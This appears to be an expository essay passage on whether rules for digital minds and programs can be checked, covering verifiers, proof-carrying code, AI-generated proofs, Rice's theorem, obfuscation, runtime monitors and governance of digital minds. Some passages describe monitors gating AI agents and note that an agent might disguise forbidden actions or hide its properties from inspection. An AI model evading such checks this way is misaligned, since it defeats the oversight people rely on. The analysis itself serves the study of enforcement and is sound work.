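Jia and colleagues examined 72 changes that popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split a program into smaller ones or simplify it. One project used seven programs for a task that needed only two. In 22 other cases, developers changed their code so that the compiler, which translates it for the machine, would produce code the verifier could analyze.

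False alarms can also do harm outside the project. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace some of them to branches that a program can never take. The verifier's descriptions of a value could contradict each other on such a branch, which proves that the branch is unreachable. The verifier kept analysing it anyway and sometimes rejected the program for what it found there. In one case, it rejected valid networking programs after a restart, which cut off an entire cluster of machines. The researchers' fix detects the contradictions and reduces performance by 1.48% on average.

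*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that any logical error in the verifier can let unsafe programs through, and that developers change the verifier with every release. According to Jia and colleagues, eBPF's safety checks are now meant in practice to stop programmers' mistakes, not deliberate attacks, and only people who already have full control of the machine can load programs. An authority enforcing the weapon rule could not assume that applicants were trustworthy.

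### Programs that come with a proof

When a check can't clear a program, whoever submitted it may be able to supply a reason to clear it. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, each program comes with a proof that it keeps the rule. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding it. A program can be admitted this way if and only if a valid proof exists for it.

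Cai and colleagues describe two research projects that have added this to eBPF. If the verifier can't use its ranges to show that a program is safe, the kernel generates the exact condition under which something would go wrong, and the applicant must prove that this condition is impossible. In the 800-byte example, the main step is that u + (800 − u) = 800. The whole proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. With such proofs, the kernel could accept thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject.

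The kernel can safely accept a proof from an untrusted source only if the program that checks the proof is correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in one project's proof checker, which was about 5,000 lines long. For some proof steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the applicant wrote, and the researchers showed that an attacker could forge a proof for an unsafe program. They replaced the checker with Keel, which they proved correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Keel rejected the forged proofs and ran 1.3 times as fast as the original checker.

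Even Keel's guarantee depends on other software, including the compiler and the part of the verifier that states what the applicant has to prove. A proof does not rule out errors in its assumptions. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a compression program that had a proof in Lean. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run.

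### What AI changes about the cost of proofs

The main objection to demanding proofs used to be how much work they took. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. By 2009, proving it correct had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day of work for each line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, and predicts that AI will make the proofs common.

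In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a kernel with 6,657 lines of code whose designers had not planned for verification. They found 11 bugs in the kernel, and the work took 102 days, including the time to develop a new proof framework. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but a computer checks it, so nobody has to read it. The researchers still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

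Smaller programs now need much less help. In May 2026, the best AI model on VeriContest, a benchmark of about a thousand short programs, proved only 14% of them correct on the first attempt. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every one. There were 1,325 theorems, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The two results aren't directly comparable because the later run used a different proof system and allowed repeated attempts. In a second run, a cheaper model proved 1,146 of the theorems and Opus proved the rest, at about a third of the first run's recorded cost.

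Verifying some security-critical software also costs little. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that generated about 5,100 theorems, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of verified code.

An authority could therefore demand proofs from many more applicants than it could have a few years ago. If an applicant's program is ordinary code and the rule forbids a precisely defined operation, an AI may be able to write the proof in minutes. Even the AI under inspection can write the proof, since the authority relies only on the proof checker.

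But someone still has to state correctly what the proof should establish. In the VeriContest run, the benchmark supplied these statements. When models had to write the statements themselves from a description of each problem, the best model succeeded only 48% of the time. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics papers into Lean, AI agents had fully translated 20 papers and Lean had accepted the proofs, but people had not finished the laborious work of confirming that the Lean statements meant the same as the originals. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem also leaves things out. It does not guarantee that xv6 ever produces any output, or that one process can't learn another's data.

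For the weapon rule, a proof that a mind never outputs any design on a fixed list would rule out only the designs on that list. Such a proof would probably also be much harder to find for a trained neural network than for xv6, because programmers divide their code into parts with separate purposes, and a proof can treat those parts one at a time. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't yet help with the suffering rule, because nobody can write down the statement that the AI would have to prove.

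## Time and memory limits

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, which have limited memory and can't run a program forever. Its proof relies on programs that can run for any length of time in any amount of memory. Once either is limited, a perfect check exists, but it may take far longer than anyone could wait.

### Rules with a deadline

If the safety rule, which bans a certain operation, covers only the first T steps of a run, we can decide whether a program complies by running it for T steps. With the same limit, checking the confidentiality rule takes two runs, one for each value of the secret, and checking the response rule takes one run for each input it covers. Rice's theorem does not apply to these rules because the number of steps a program takes is an internal property.

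A rule with a deadline permits anything after the deadline, however late it is. On Pérez-Acle's machine, a program can count down from d and then perform the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If the deadline is a million steps, counting down from 500,000 is enough to evade it.

The gap doesn't matter if the computer actually stops every program at the deadline. The blockchain Ethereum has a similar limit. Whoever submits a transaction pays for its computation in units called gas, and if the gas runs out, the network stops the transaction and undoes its changes to the ledger. The network can therefore run a program without predicting what it will do. An authority could also limit the computation of digital minds, but it couldn't undo any suffering that happened before they reached the limit.

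### Why a perfect check can't be much faster

Reading a program's code is often quicker than running it. Countdown loops a trillion times to get from a trillion to 0, but a reader can see from the code right away that it will output 0. Pérez-Acle's third theorem is that no checker can save time like this on every program and always be right.

Suppose a checker takes a program and a number T, and always correctly determines whether the program keeps the safety rule for T steps. We can write a contrary program with a deadline:

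```
contrary():
    me = the text of this program
    if the checker clears me for T steps, perform the forbidden operation
    otherwise, stop
```

If the checker finishes well before the deadline of T steps, its verdict is wrong. Either it clears the program, which then breaks the rule before the deadline, or it rejects the program, which then never breaks the rule. The checker can be right only if it takes so long that the program cannot act on the verdict before the deadline. It can then correctly clear the program, because the forbidden operation comes too late to count.

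For a standard model of a computer, Pérez-Acle's result is

c(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

Here t is the number of steps the checker takes on the contrary program, and ℓ is the length of the checker's input. The constant c allows for the extra time needed to run the checker inside another program, and c₀ for the time needed to act on the verdict. Since ℓ is much smaller than T, t must grow in proportion to T. On models of computation where running one program inside another is less efficient, t may grow more slowly, but at least as fast as some fixed root of T.

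The contrary program is short, even when T is huge. It contains the checker, which is the same for every T, and the number T, which takes only 40 binary digits if T is a trillion. Each extra digit doubles T, and so roughly doubles the checker's work. The time a perfect checker needs can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the program.

One of the gatekeepers in Pérez-Acle's simulations ran each program for half the time limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, the gatekeeper cleared its contrary program after 513 steps, which then broke the rule at step 515.

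Similar programs defeat fast checkers for the other two rules. For the confidentiality rule, the program publishes the secret if the checker approves the program, and publishes nothing otherwise. For the response rule, the program runs forever if the checker approves it, and answers immediately otherwise.

The theorem's proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. It adapts the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The new theorem applies only to checkers that are right about every program, and it does not establish how long they take on average. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can be much faster.

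An authority could run a program in a sandbox instead of checking it in advance. A sandbox is an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. Running the program this way also takes about T steps, so in the worst case a perfect advance check is no faster, except perhaps by a constant factor. This makes the sandbox an attractive way to enforce a ban on outputting a weapon design. It doesn't help with the suffering rule, because a mind can suffer in a sandbox too.

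### Limited memory

A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it takes no input, it must stop or repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps, so we can decide whether it keeps the safety rule forever by running it for that long.

Checking every state a program could be in quickly becomes impossible in practice. With 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 38 characters of text, a program has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A computer that took a billion billion steps per second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to go through them all. An ordinary laptop has more than 10¹¹ bits of memory.

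Pérez-Acle applies his theorem with T = 2ᵐ and concludes that a perfect checker must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some program whose text has a length roughly proportional to m. He presents this as the time needed to check machines with m bits of memory, but the program in the proof runs the checker, which may need far more than m bits. The bound therefore holds for rules with a deadline of 2ᵐ steps, but not necessarily for programs that run in m bits of memory.

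For programs that do fit, nobody has proved that a perfect check must be slow. Such a check can run in time polynomial in the program's length and m if and only if P = PSPACE, meaning that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory is also solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that P = PSPACE, but the question is open.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is right about every program that fits in m bits must use more than m − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. Otherwise, the contrary program would fit in m bits, and the checker would be wrong about it. So the inspector's computer can't have much less memory than the largest mind it has to judge. It doesn't need much more, because it can run a program and count its steps in about 2m bits, but it lacks the time to do this.

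### Short certificates

An applicant might save the authority work by supplying a certificate. The number of the step at which a violation happens is enough to certify it, but checking this could take all T steps. We would like certificates that are short and quick to check even when T is very large.

Nobody knows whether such certificates exist for every program. Pérez-Acle points out that, on standard machines, deciding whether a program breaks the rule within T steps is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. If every violation had a short certificate, all those problems would be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. He described this as an open question in November 2026.

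If P = NP, some programs lack a short certificate, because any property with quickly checkable certificates for every program could also be decided quickly, which his theorem rules out. Whether P = NP was still unknown in late November 2026. An authority can therefore be certain that a perfect check is sometimes slow, but it can't be certain that some programs lack a short certificate.

### Rice's theorem for circuits

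So far, the mind has run on one fixed input. But a 300-bit message to the mind could have any of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ values, so a perfect check may be slow even if each run takes a fraction of a second.

Computer scientists study this problem using Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of parts that compute "and", "or" and "not". Here, a circuit takes n bits as input and outputs one bit. Chapman and Williams (2021) point out in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* that all extensional properties of circuits are decidable, because we can try all 2ⁿ inputs, as we can with neural networks of fixed size. Rice's theorem is therefore false for circuits, but we could look for a version about what we can decide in polynomial time.

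Some non-trivial extensional properties of circuits are easy to decide. For example, we can find out whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its input bits are 0 by running it once. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan noticed that this rules out the simplest version of Rice's theorem for circuits, in which every such property would be hard to decide.

They instead considered properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1, such as "exactly seven" or "an odd number". They proved that checking any non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard as any problem in the class UP, where each problem has at most one solution and solutions are quick to check. Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended this in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* to problems that may have several solutions, up to a fixed number.

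A ban on a visible act fits this pattern. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when it performs the banned act and 0 otherwise. It complies with the ban exactly when the number of inputs that make it output 1 is zero. Deciding this quickly for every circuit would show that P = NP, as it would for the neural networks discussed earlier.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues counted a property as trivial if we can decide it quickly just by running the circuit on inputs of our choice, without seeing its design. They conjectured that we can't decide any other extensional property quickly, even if we can see the design. They called this the "Scaled-down Rice's Theorem", and it later became known as the Black-Box Hypothesis.

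If we can only run a circuit with n input bits, finding out whether it ever outputs 1 may take all 2ⁿ inputs, because it might output 1 on just one of them. A quantum computer would still need about 2^(n/2) runs, or roughly 10⁴⁵ for 300 bits. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) explains that if we have the circuit's design, asking whether a polynomial-time method exists is the same as asking whether P = NP. If P = NP, seeing the design helps enormously and the hypothesis is false. Proving the hypothesis would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody had done by late November 2026.

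Disproving it also looks difficult. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence for this using properties that can change when a circuit's output changes on a single input, such as outputting 1 on an odd number of inputs. Suppose we could decide this property quickly, and we want to know whether a circuit C ever outputs 1. A standard random method turns C into a new circuit that never outputs 1 if C never does, and otherwise has a reasonable chance of outputting 1 on exactly one input. Testing whether the new circuit outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs would then give evidence about whether C ever outputs 1.

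Impagliazzo and colleagues show that many other possible counterexamples to the hypothesis would also give a far faster way to find out whether C ever outputs 1 than trying every input. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when such a method exists.

Chapman and Williams prove the hypothesis for some weak checkers, using a construction like the wrapper in the proof of Rice's theorem. Let f be a function that ordinary circuits can compute but the checker can't. Let A be a circuit that has some extensional property and B one that lacks it. For any input y, we can write:

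```
switch(x):
    compute f(y)
    if the result is 1, run A on x and output the result
    otherwise, run B on x and output the result
```

A checker that could decide whether this circuit has the property would also compute f(y), which is impossible. For example, polynomial-size checkers with a fixed number of layers of gates can't decide any non-trivial extensional property of circuits in general. A checker can therefore fail completely if it is too weak compared with the programs it inspects.

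### Learning more from code than from running it

Barak and colleagues proved that there is no perfect obfuscator, which would rewrite any program so that it computed the same function but its text revealed nothing we couldn't efficiently learn by running it. If one existed, the only useful thing to do with a program in practice would be to run it, as Rice's theorem can seem to imply.

The idea behind their proof is simple. Choose two long random strings, a and b, and write two programs:

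```
lock(x):
    if x = a, output b
    otherwise, output 0

test(p):
    if program p outputs b on input a within a set time, output 1
    otherwise, output 0
```

Anyone who has the text of "lock", however scrambled, can give it to "test" and get 1. Someone who can only run the two programs will almost certainly never guess a, so to them "lock" looks like a program that always outputs 0. They also have no text to give to "test" that would make it output 1.

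Combining both programs into one circuit is harder, because the circuit would have to read its own design, which is longer than its fixed input. Barak and colleagues solve this problem with encryption. They assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone given a circuit that computes the same function as one of theirs can quickly recover the original design. But someone who can only run the circuit can't predict even one particular bit of information about it noticeably better than by guessing.

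This refutes a version of the Black-Box Hypothesis in which the checker only has to be right about circuits from a chosen family. The original hypothesis, which covers all circuits, was "still a major open problem" in 2021, according to Chapman and Williams. But the circuits show that an authority can sometimes learn from a mind's code what no feasible amount of testing would uncover, even about properties that depend only on outputs.

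An applicant can still hide a lot. Barak and colleagues also define a weaker tool, the indistinguishability obfuscator. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient procedure can tell their obfuscated versions apart. They didn't know how to build an efficient one, but in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how, assuming certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

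This matters more for internal properties. Sore_zero is the version of Zero that suffers for a moment before it outputs 0. Suppose we write both programs as circuits of the same size and obfuscate them. Any efficient check will almost always give the same result for both. So if one obfuscated circuit suffers and the other doesn't, the check can't reliably classify both correctly.

But obfuscation might also remove the suffering. Barak and colleagues describe a very slow obfuscator that replaces each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and function. It would turn both of our circuits into the same one, which need not contain the steps that made sore_zero suffer.

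A mind's data can also be hidden from an inspector, because computers can now run programs on encrypted data without decrypting it.

### When the check breaks the rule

Test-running a mind that suffers breaks the rule against suffering. If simulations of suffering minds also suffer, then a check that simulates such a mind for T steps breaks the rule too, even if it outputs only "yes" or "no".

If the authority could recognise suffering as soon as it began, it could stop the simulation then. But it could do the same with the original mind, so there is no benefit to simulating it first. If the simulated mind does not suffer, the authority has created a second mind that was doing well, and deleting it might also be wrong.

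Pérez-Acle's theorem limits how quickly a checker can finish, not what it does in that time, so it doesn't follow that every perfect check has to cause suffering. The theorem's proof also doesn't apply directly to suffering, because the contrary program runs the checker, which might itself suffer. Hertel's similar bound on n-step detectors has the same gap.

Range analysis can lose its apparent safety advantage over simulation when a program's input is known exactly. The program "double" adds 5 to its input and then doubles the result. If the input is known to be 3, the ranges shrink to the single numbers 8 and 16, and the analysis has run the program. Similarly, a precise enough analysis of a mind with a known starting state and known inputs would go through the same states as the mind. A rougher analysis is less likely to involve suffering but more likely to return "don't know", and nobody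 knows how rough it has to be to avoid suffering.

A check might also cause suffering unrelated to the program it examines. For example, a checker might try to work out a program's purpose by modelling the person who wrote it, and a detailed enough model could suffer even if the program is a spreadsheet.

The authority can't rely on the checker to rule out harm from running the checker itself. Before running it on a program, the authority would need to know that this run is harmless. Using the checker to find out would require another run, which the authority would also need to know is harmless, and so on. The authority has to establish in some other way that the checker is harmless on every input.

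That may be easier for a small proof checker, which only compares each line of a proof with a fixed list of rules. Even so, a proof might list all the mind's states and show that each follows from the one before. Checking it would then be a lot like running the mind. And whoever found the proof may have caused suffering by running the mind to find it.

Simulating a mind that designs a weapon puts the design in the checker's memory. If the ban on forming designs in thought also applies to the authority's own computers, the check violates it. But a design does no harm until someone uses it, so the authority can isolate the checker, release only the verdict and erase the rest. Erasing a simulation of a suffering mind doesn't undo the suffering.

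A checker that compares outputs with a fixed list of banned designs doesn't need to simulate anything, but if it stores the list, it is a collection of weapon blueprints. To avoid this, the authority could use a one-way function to turn each design into a short code, or fingerprint, and give the checker only the fingerprints. The checker would compute the fingerprint of anything a mind outputs and look for a match, but this would catch only exact copies. To recognise a new design that works like a listed one, the checker would need to contain some knowledge of how the weapon works.

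## Bans written so that compliance can be checked

Lawmakers often replace a rule that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. Police can't easily measure at the roadside whether someone is too drunk to drive safely, so many countries ban driving above a fixed blood alcohol concentration. This rule catches some people who could still drive well and misses some who can't, but the police can check it in minutes. An authority could change the weapon rule and the suffering rule in a similar way. It could ask what a program is about to do, what it has already done, or how it was built, rather than whether it will ever do something forbidden.

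### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor watches a program as it runs and stops it before it takes a forbidden action. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program as soon as it tries to send a message.

No procedure can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will break this rule, but the monitor can enforce it without such a prediction. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that monitors can enforce some undecidable rules because they can wait until the forbidden event is about to happen.

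The ban on outputting the forbidden string is one of these. A monitor can hold each message until it is complete and block it if it contains the string. It has to hold the whole message because, if it released one character at a time, it would release all but the last character of the string before blocking anything.

A mind might also send a weapon design in several parts that look harmless separately, so the monitor would have to remember earlier messages. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that check an AI agent's emails and payments before they take effect. One rule limits how much money the agent may send to each recipient in a day, and the gate enforces it by keeping a running total for each one.

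Schneider proves that monitors can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules whose every violation occurs at a definite point in a single run and can't be undone by anything that happens later. A requirement that a program eventually answer is not a safety property, because a program that hasn't answered yet still might. Confidentiality isn't one either, because it depends on what the program would have done with a different secret, and a monitor observes only one run.

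An authority can enforce some of these other rules by rewriting the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence must stay secret. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. The authority can change the program so that any list of files it requests omits the secret one. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so the authority doesn't need to know which kind it has. The authority could similarly withhold data about pathogens from a mind without predicting what the mind would do with them, although a capable mind might work out the missing data.

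Neither method contradicts Rice's theorem, because neither classifies the original program. As Pérez-Acle says of monitors, they change what happens when the program runs.

### Stopping a design and noticing suffering

A monitor can't prevent everything it can see. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

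- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this. It can't prevent the failure, but it can block logins until enough time has passed.
- The system must deliver what a user requests within three units of time. A monitor can't enforce this, because the violation happens when the clock ticks, and stopping the system doesn't stop the clock.

Schneider notes that a deadline counted in the program's own steps would be different, because a program takes no more steps once the monitor has stopped it.

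A monitor placed between a mind and the outside world can stop the mind from sending out a weapon design, whatever it has been thinking. The authority could then enforce only the output ban and leave the mind's thoughts alone. The monitor still has to recognise weapon designs, and the mind must be unable to tamper with it. The monitor also has to cover every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside a system.

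For the suffering rule, the monitor would need to see the mind's internal states and have a reliable test for suffering, because what Arbital calls mindcrime may leave no trace in the outputs. Even then, the test would detect suffering only after it had begun, so the monitor could pause the mind to prevent more suffering but couldn't prevent the first moment.

One response is to have the monitor work out what the next step would do before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues assume that monitors can do this, since they otherwise could not determine which steps to block. Working out that the next step would send an email is harmless, but computing a state of suffering in advance may itself cause the suffering.

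A safer ban would rely on a warning sign that always comes before suffering and involves none. The monitor could then pause any mind that showed the sign. This ban would be stricter, and would interrupt some minds that were never going to suffer. Nobody has found such a sign for digital minds.

Hamlen and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary computing. A program signals that it has finished with a shared resource, and a service gives the resource to a second program. The service can't take it back from either. If the first program uses the resource again, a monitor will detect it, but by then both programs have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to determine at the time of the signal whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. Enforcing the suffering rule also requires an answer before anything has visibly gone wrong.

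The monitor's response can also do harm. Hamlen and colleagues count a mechanism as enforcing a rule only if the mechanism itself obeys the rule. For example, a monitor whose only response is to end programs can't enforce a rule against ending programs. If ending a mind is wrong, the monitor should be able to pause one and save its state, especially since some of its alarms will be false.

### Requiring something a program visibly does

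Pérez-Acle advises anyone who writes rules for programs to require a visible action, rather than require that a program never do something or always eventually do it. His examples include publishing a signed statement before acting and calling an audit procedure on input 0. We can confirm that a program complies by running it until it has done what the rule requires, and nothing it does later can undo its compliance.

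We can confirm that a program has violated a ban, but not that it complies. If a program is required to publish a statement, we can confirm compliance once it does, but we can't confirm a violation, because the program could still publish later. Setting a deadline solves this problem, because we then need to run the program only until the deadline.

If the rule required a signed statement in reply to every request, compliance would be no easier to confirm than with the response rule. But if the program must publish the statement before it reads any request, a single run is enough to check compliance for every request.

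The required act is usually not what the authority cares about. A mind could sign a statement that it will not suffer and then suffer, and a program could call the audit procedure and then design a weapon. The requirement is useful only if the act makes suffering or weapon design less likely or less harmful.

For example, the authority could require a mind to begin by giving a monitor control of its network connection. We can confirm that the mind has done this, and the monitor can then block any weapon design it detects. The authority could also require a proof of compliance, as in proof-carrying code. A signed statement does less, but it may still help, as a signature on a tax return does, by identifying someone the authority can punish if the statement is false.

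### Rules about architecture, hardware and licences

An authority could also regulate the machines and designs that people use to build minds. For example, it could require a licence to run a computer with more than a certain amount of memory. An inspector can check this by measuring the computer's memory, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the rule isn't about what a program does. A ban on neural networks with recurrent (feedback) connections is also easy to check if the inspector has the network's wiring diagram.

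These rules can be poor substitutes for the ones the authority wants. A memory limit would affect weather forecasters and would not stop a small mind from suffering. A ban on recurrent connections would prevent suffering only if suffering required them. Even then, a network without recurrent connections could write and run a program that simulates a network that has them, unless the authority also controlled its tools.

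*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban on the creation of digital minds?* (Saad, 2026) considers less absolute rules. Saad uses "digital minds" to mean AI systems that deserve moral consideration for their own sake, and thinks society should try to prevent their creation, at least in the near term. According to Saad, people often dismiss this idea because they assume that prevention requires a ban, perhaps a worldwide one, and that such a ban is unachievable.

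Saad rejects the first assumption because prevention can partly succeed, as when a vaccine reduces a disease without eliminating it. A government could make digital minds rarer by making it more expensive or inconvenient to build systems with possible signs of moral status ("markers"), such as a body, continual learning, or certain kinds of recurrent processing.

Governments could tax systems according to their markers of moral status, or subsidise competitive systems without them. They could also make developers liable for mistreating digital minds and require them to buy insurance. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to submit it for evaluation. If its markers made moral status sufficiently probable, the system would need further tests, or the developer would have to report on how it is treated or get a licence. To get the licence, the developer might have to interview the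 system about its welfare, preserve its weights, and let it leave interactions. Some developers would presumably avoid the markers so that these requirements didn't apply to them.

These measures use probabilities and don't require a correct yes or no for every program, so an evaluator who is unsure about a system can still give a useful estimate.

One objection is that competition will force developers to use whichever design works best, even if it includes markers. Saad replies that developers don't search every possible design, and that early choices can last because switching is expensive. Some markers may also be replaceable. For instance, an external memory might do part of what continual learning does. This is plausible, but Saad offers it only as a possibility and doesn't show that any particular marker can be replaced.

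Saad acknowledges the harder problem that developers may exploit loopholes in how evaluators define the markers, or make the markers harder to detect. A tax could then leave as many digital minds in existence while making them harder to recognise and protect. Any rule that uses an easily checked feature as a substitute for suffering has this weakness.

In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, Saad suggests that prevention should end when certain conditions hold. These might include enough evidence about which systems are digital minds, institutions that would protect them, and reliable ways of monitoring their welfare. This seems sensible if the main reason for prevention is ignorance. But the authority would only need a reliable way of monitoring the kinds of mind it plans to allow. It should not wait for a perfect test of arbitrary programs, which may be impossible.

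### Who bears the cost of "don't know"

When a check returns "don't know", the authority still has to decide whether the mind may run. Refusing harms minds that would have complied but couldn't show it, along with anyone they would have helped, while letting the mind run puts possible victims at risk.

The victims under the weapon rule could be millions of people who had no part in the decision, whereas the victim under the suffering rule might be the mind that the authority admits, or another mind inside it that nobody knows about. The harm done by refusal is also less clear under the suffering rule. People disagree about whether a mind that never runs has lost anything, but an emulated person whose computer the authority switches off may lose the rest of a life. The authority could therefore reasonably demand more evidence before stopping an existing mind than before refusing to start a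 new one. Saad's further tests shift some of the burden of doubt to the developer, who has to pay for them and wait for the results.

The number of mistakes matters as well as who bears them. Suppose that there are a billion minds and that one in a million breaks the rule. A check catches 99.9% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of the minds that comply. The results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
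|---|---|---|
| **Minds that break the rule** (1,000) | 999 | 1 |
| **Minds that keep the rule** (999,999,000) | 999,999 | 998,999,001 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is correct, even though the check correctly classifies 99.9% of compliant minds and 99.9% of violators. Almost all minds comply, so a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the violators do. If the authority refused every flagged mind, it would refuse about a million compliant minds to stop 999 violators. It would also miss one violator, which could be disastrous if that mind were designing a weapon.

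A second check with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running it only on the flagged minds would leave about 998 violators and 1,000 innocent minds flagged, so about half of the remaining flags would be correct. But two checks that look for the same signs will often make the same mistakes.

The authority could also make the check less sensitive. If it caught 99% of violators and wrongly flagged 0.001% of other minds, there would be about 10,000 false alarms instead of a million, but ten violators would get through instead of one. That might be a good tradeoff for a rule against minor harms but a terrible one for the weapon rule.

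Rice's theorem doesn't give any of these rates. For a finite collection such as these billion minds, it is consistent with a check that is right about all of them and with one that is wrong about most. Pérez-Acle says his theorems don't give a probability of harm either. The authority would have to estimate the error rates by testing the check on minds whose status it already knew, which is particularly difficult for suffering.

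Test results may also stop being accurate once the authority starts to use the check. Ray shows that tests on an agent without a gate need not reveal how well the gate will work, because an agent may try something different after the gate blocks it. An agent, or someone attacking it, might also disguise a forbidden action as a harmless one to get it past the check.

### Does undecidability justify reading minds?

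Someone might use Rice's theorem to argue for inspecting private thoughts. Checking a mind's outputs won't reveal a weapon design that never leaves it, and a search of its code for suspicious words is easy to evade. They would conclude that because shallow checks fail, inspectors must read or run everything.

The checker in Rice's theorem can read the whole program and run it for any number of steps, and it still can't always be right. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer deep inspection to shallow inspection. An authority that read every thought of every mind would still have no general method for predicting what those minds would do.

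Pérez-Acle's result about deadlines adds a little support to the argument, because an authority that insisted on a perfect check might end up having to run every program. But to enforce a ban on outputs, the authority could run each mind in a sandbox without inspecting the mind's thoughts.

There is a better, statistical argument for looking deeper. Ray considers a single decision in which the gate doesn't affect the information it receives. For any given rate of missed violations, the lowest possible rate of false alarms depends on what the gate can see. More information can never raise this minimum and may lower it. With a million innocent minds flagged, the authority would have a good reason to examine the flagged minds more closely, though not the full billion. It can weigh the benefit against the intrusion.

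How much the authority needs to see depends largely on what it bans and how it checks. The table compares four approaches.

| Method | What the authority learns about the mind | What the method can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on outputs | What it sends, or only what the monitor blocks if the monitor is automatic | Stops weapon designs that the monitor recognises from getting out |
| Monitor on thoughts | Potentially everything it thinks | Stops violations that the monitor recognises, but suffering only after it starts |
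| Proof supplied by the mind | Its code and the reasons why it complies, unless the authority sees only the verdict | Establishes whatever the proof states, before the mind runs |
| Approved architecture | Its general design, memory limits and tools | Establishes only what is true of every mind with that architecture |

An emulated brain's code and data contain the person's memories, so giving them to an inspector to check a proof could reveal as much as reading the person's thoughts. The authority could reduce this risk by isolating the proof checker so that it releases only the verdict. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince someone that a valid proof exists without revealing it, though this might take an enormous amount of computation for a program as large as a mind. With either method, the authority would also need to know that the program in the proof is the one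 being run.

Approving a mind's architecture can reveal much less about the individual than inspecting its thoughts. If a mind has no connection to the outside world, it can't send out a weapon design, and an inspector can confirm this without knowing what it thinks about. But approving the architecture is enough only if it guarantees compliance whatever the mind has learned. Nobody knows of an architecture that would allow a capable mind and rule out suffering with certainty.

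Human law also enforces bans, such as the one on fraud, without a perfect test or access to everyone's thoughts. Countries restrict explosives and some other things people need to commit serious crimes, and they investigate when there is evidence. Criminal courts also have a rule for "don't know", which is to acquit the defendant unless the prosecution proves guilt. This rule protects the accused at some risk to possible victims, whereas a check that refuses every unproven mind does the reverse.

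For the weapon rule, the comparison supports monitoring outputs, materials and laboratories before inspecting thoughts. It is less reassuring for the suffering rule, because a violation may leave no evidence outside the computer. Cruelty to children at home can also be hard to detect, but most countries do not search every home for it. Officials usually enter when a teacher, doctor or neighbour has given them a reason to. An authority could require similar grounds before searching a private computer, but if only the owner knows that a mind is running on it, nobody else can report that something is wrong.
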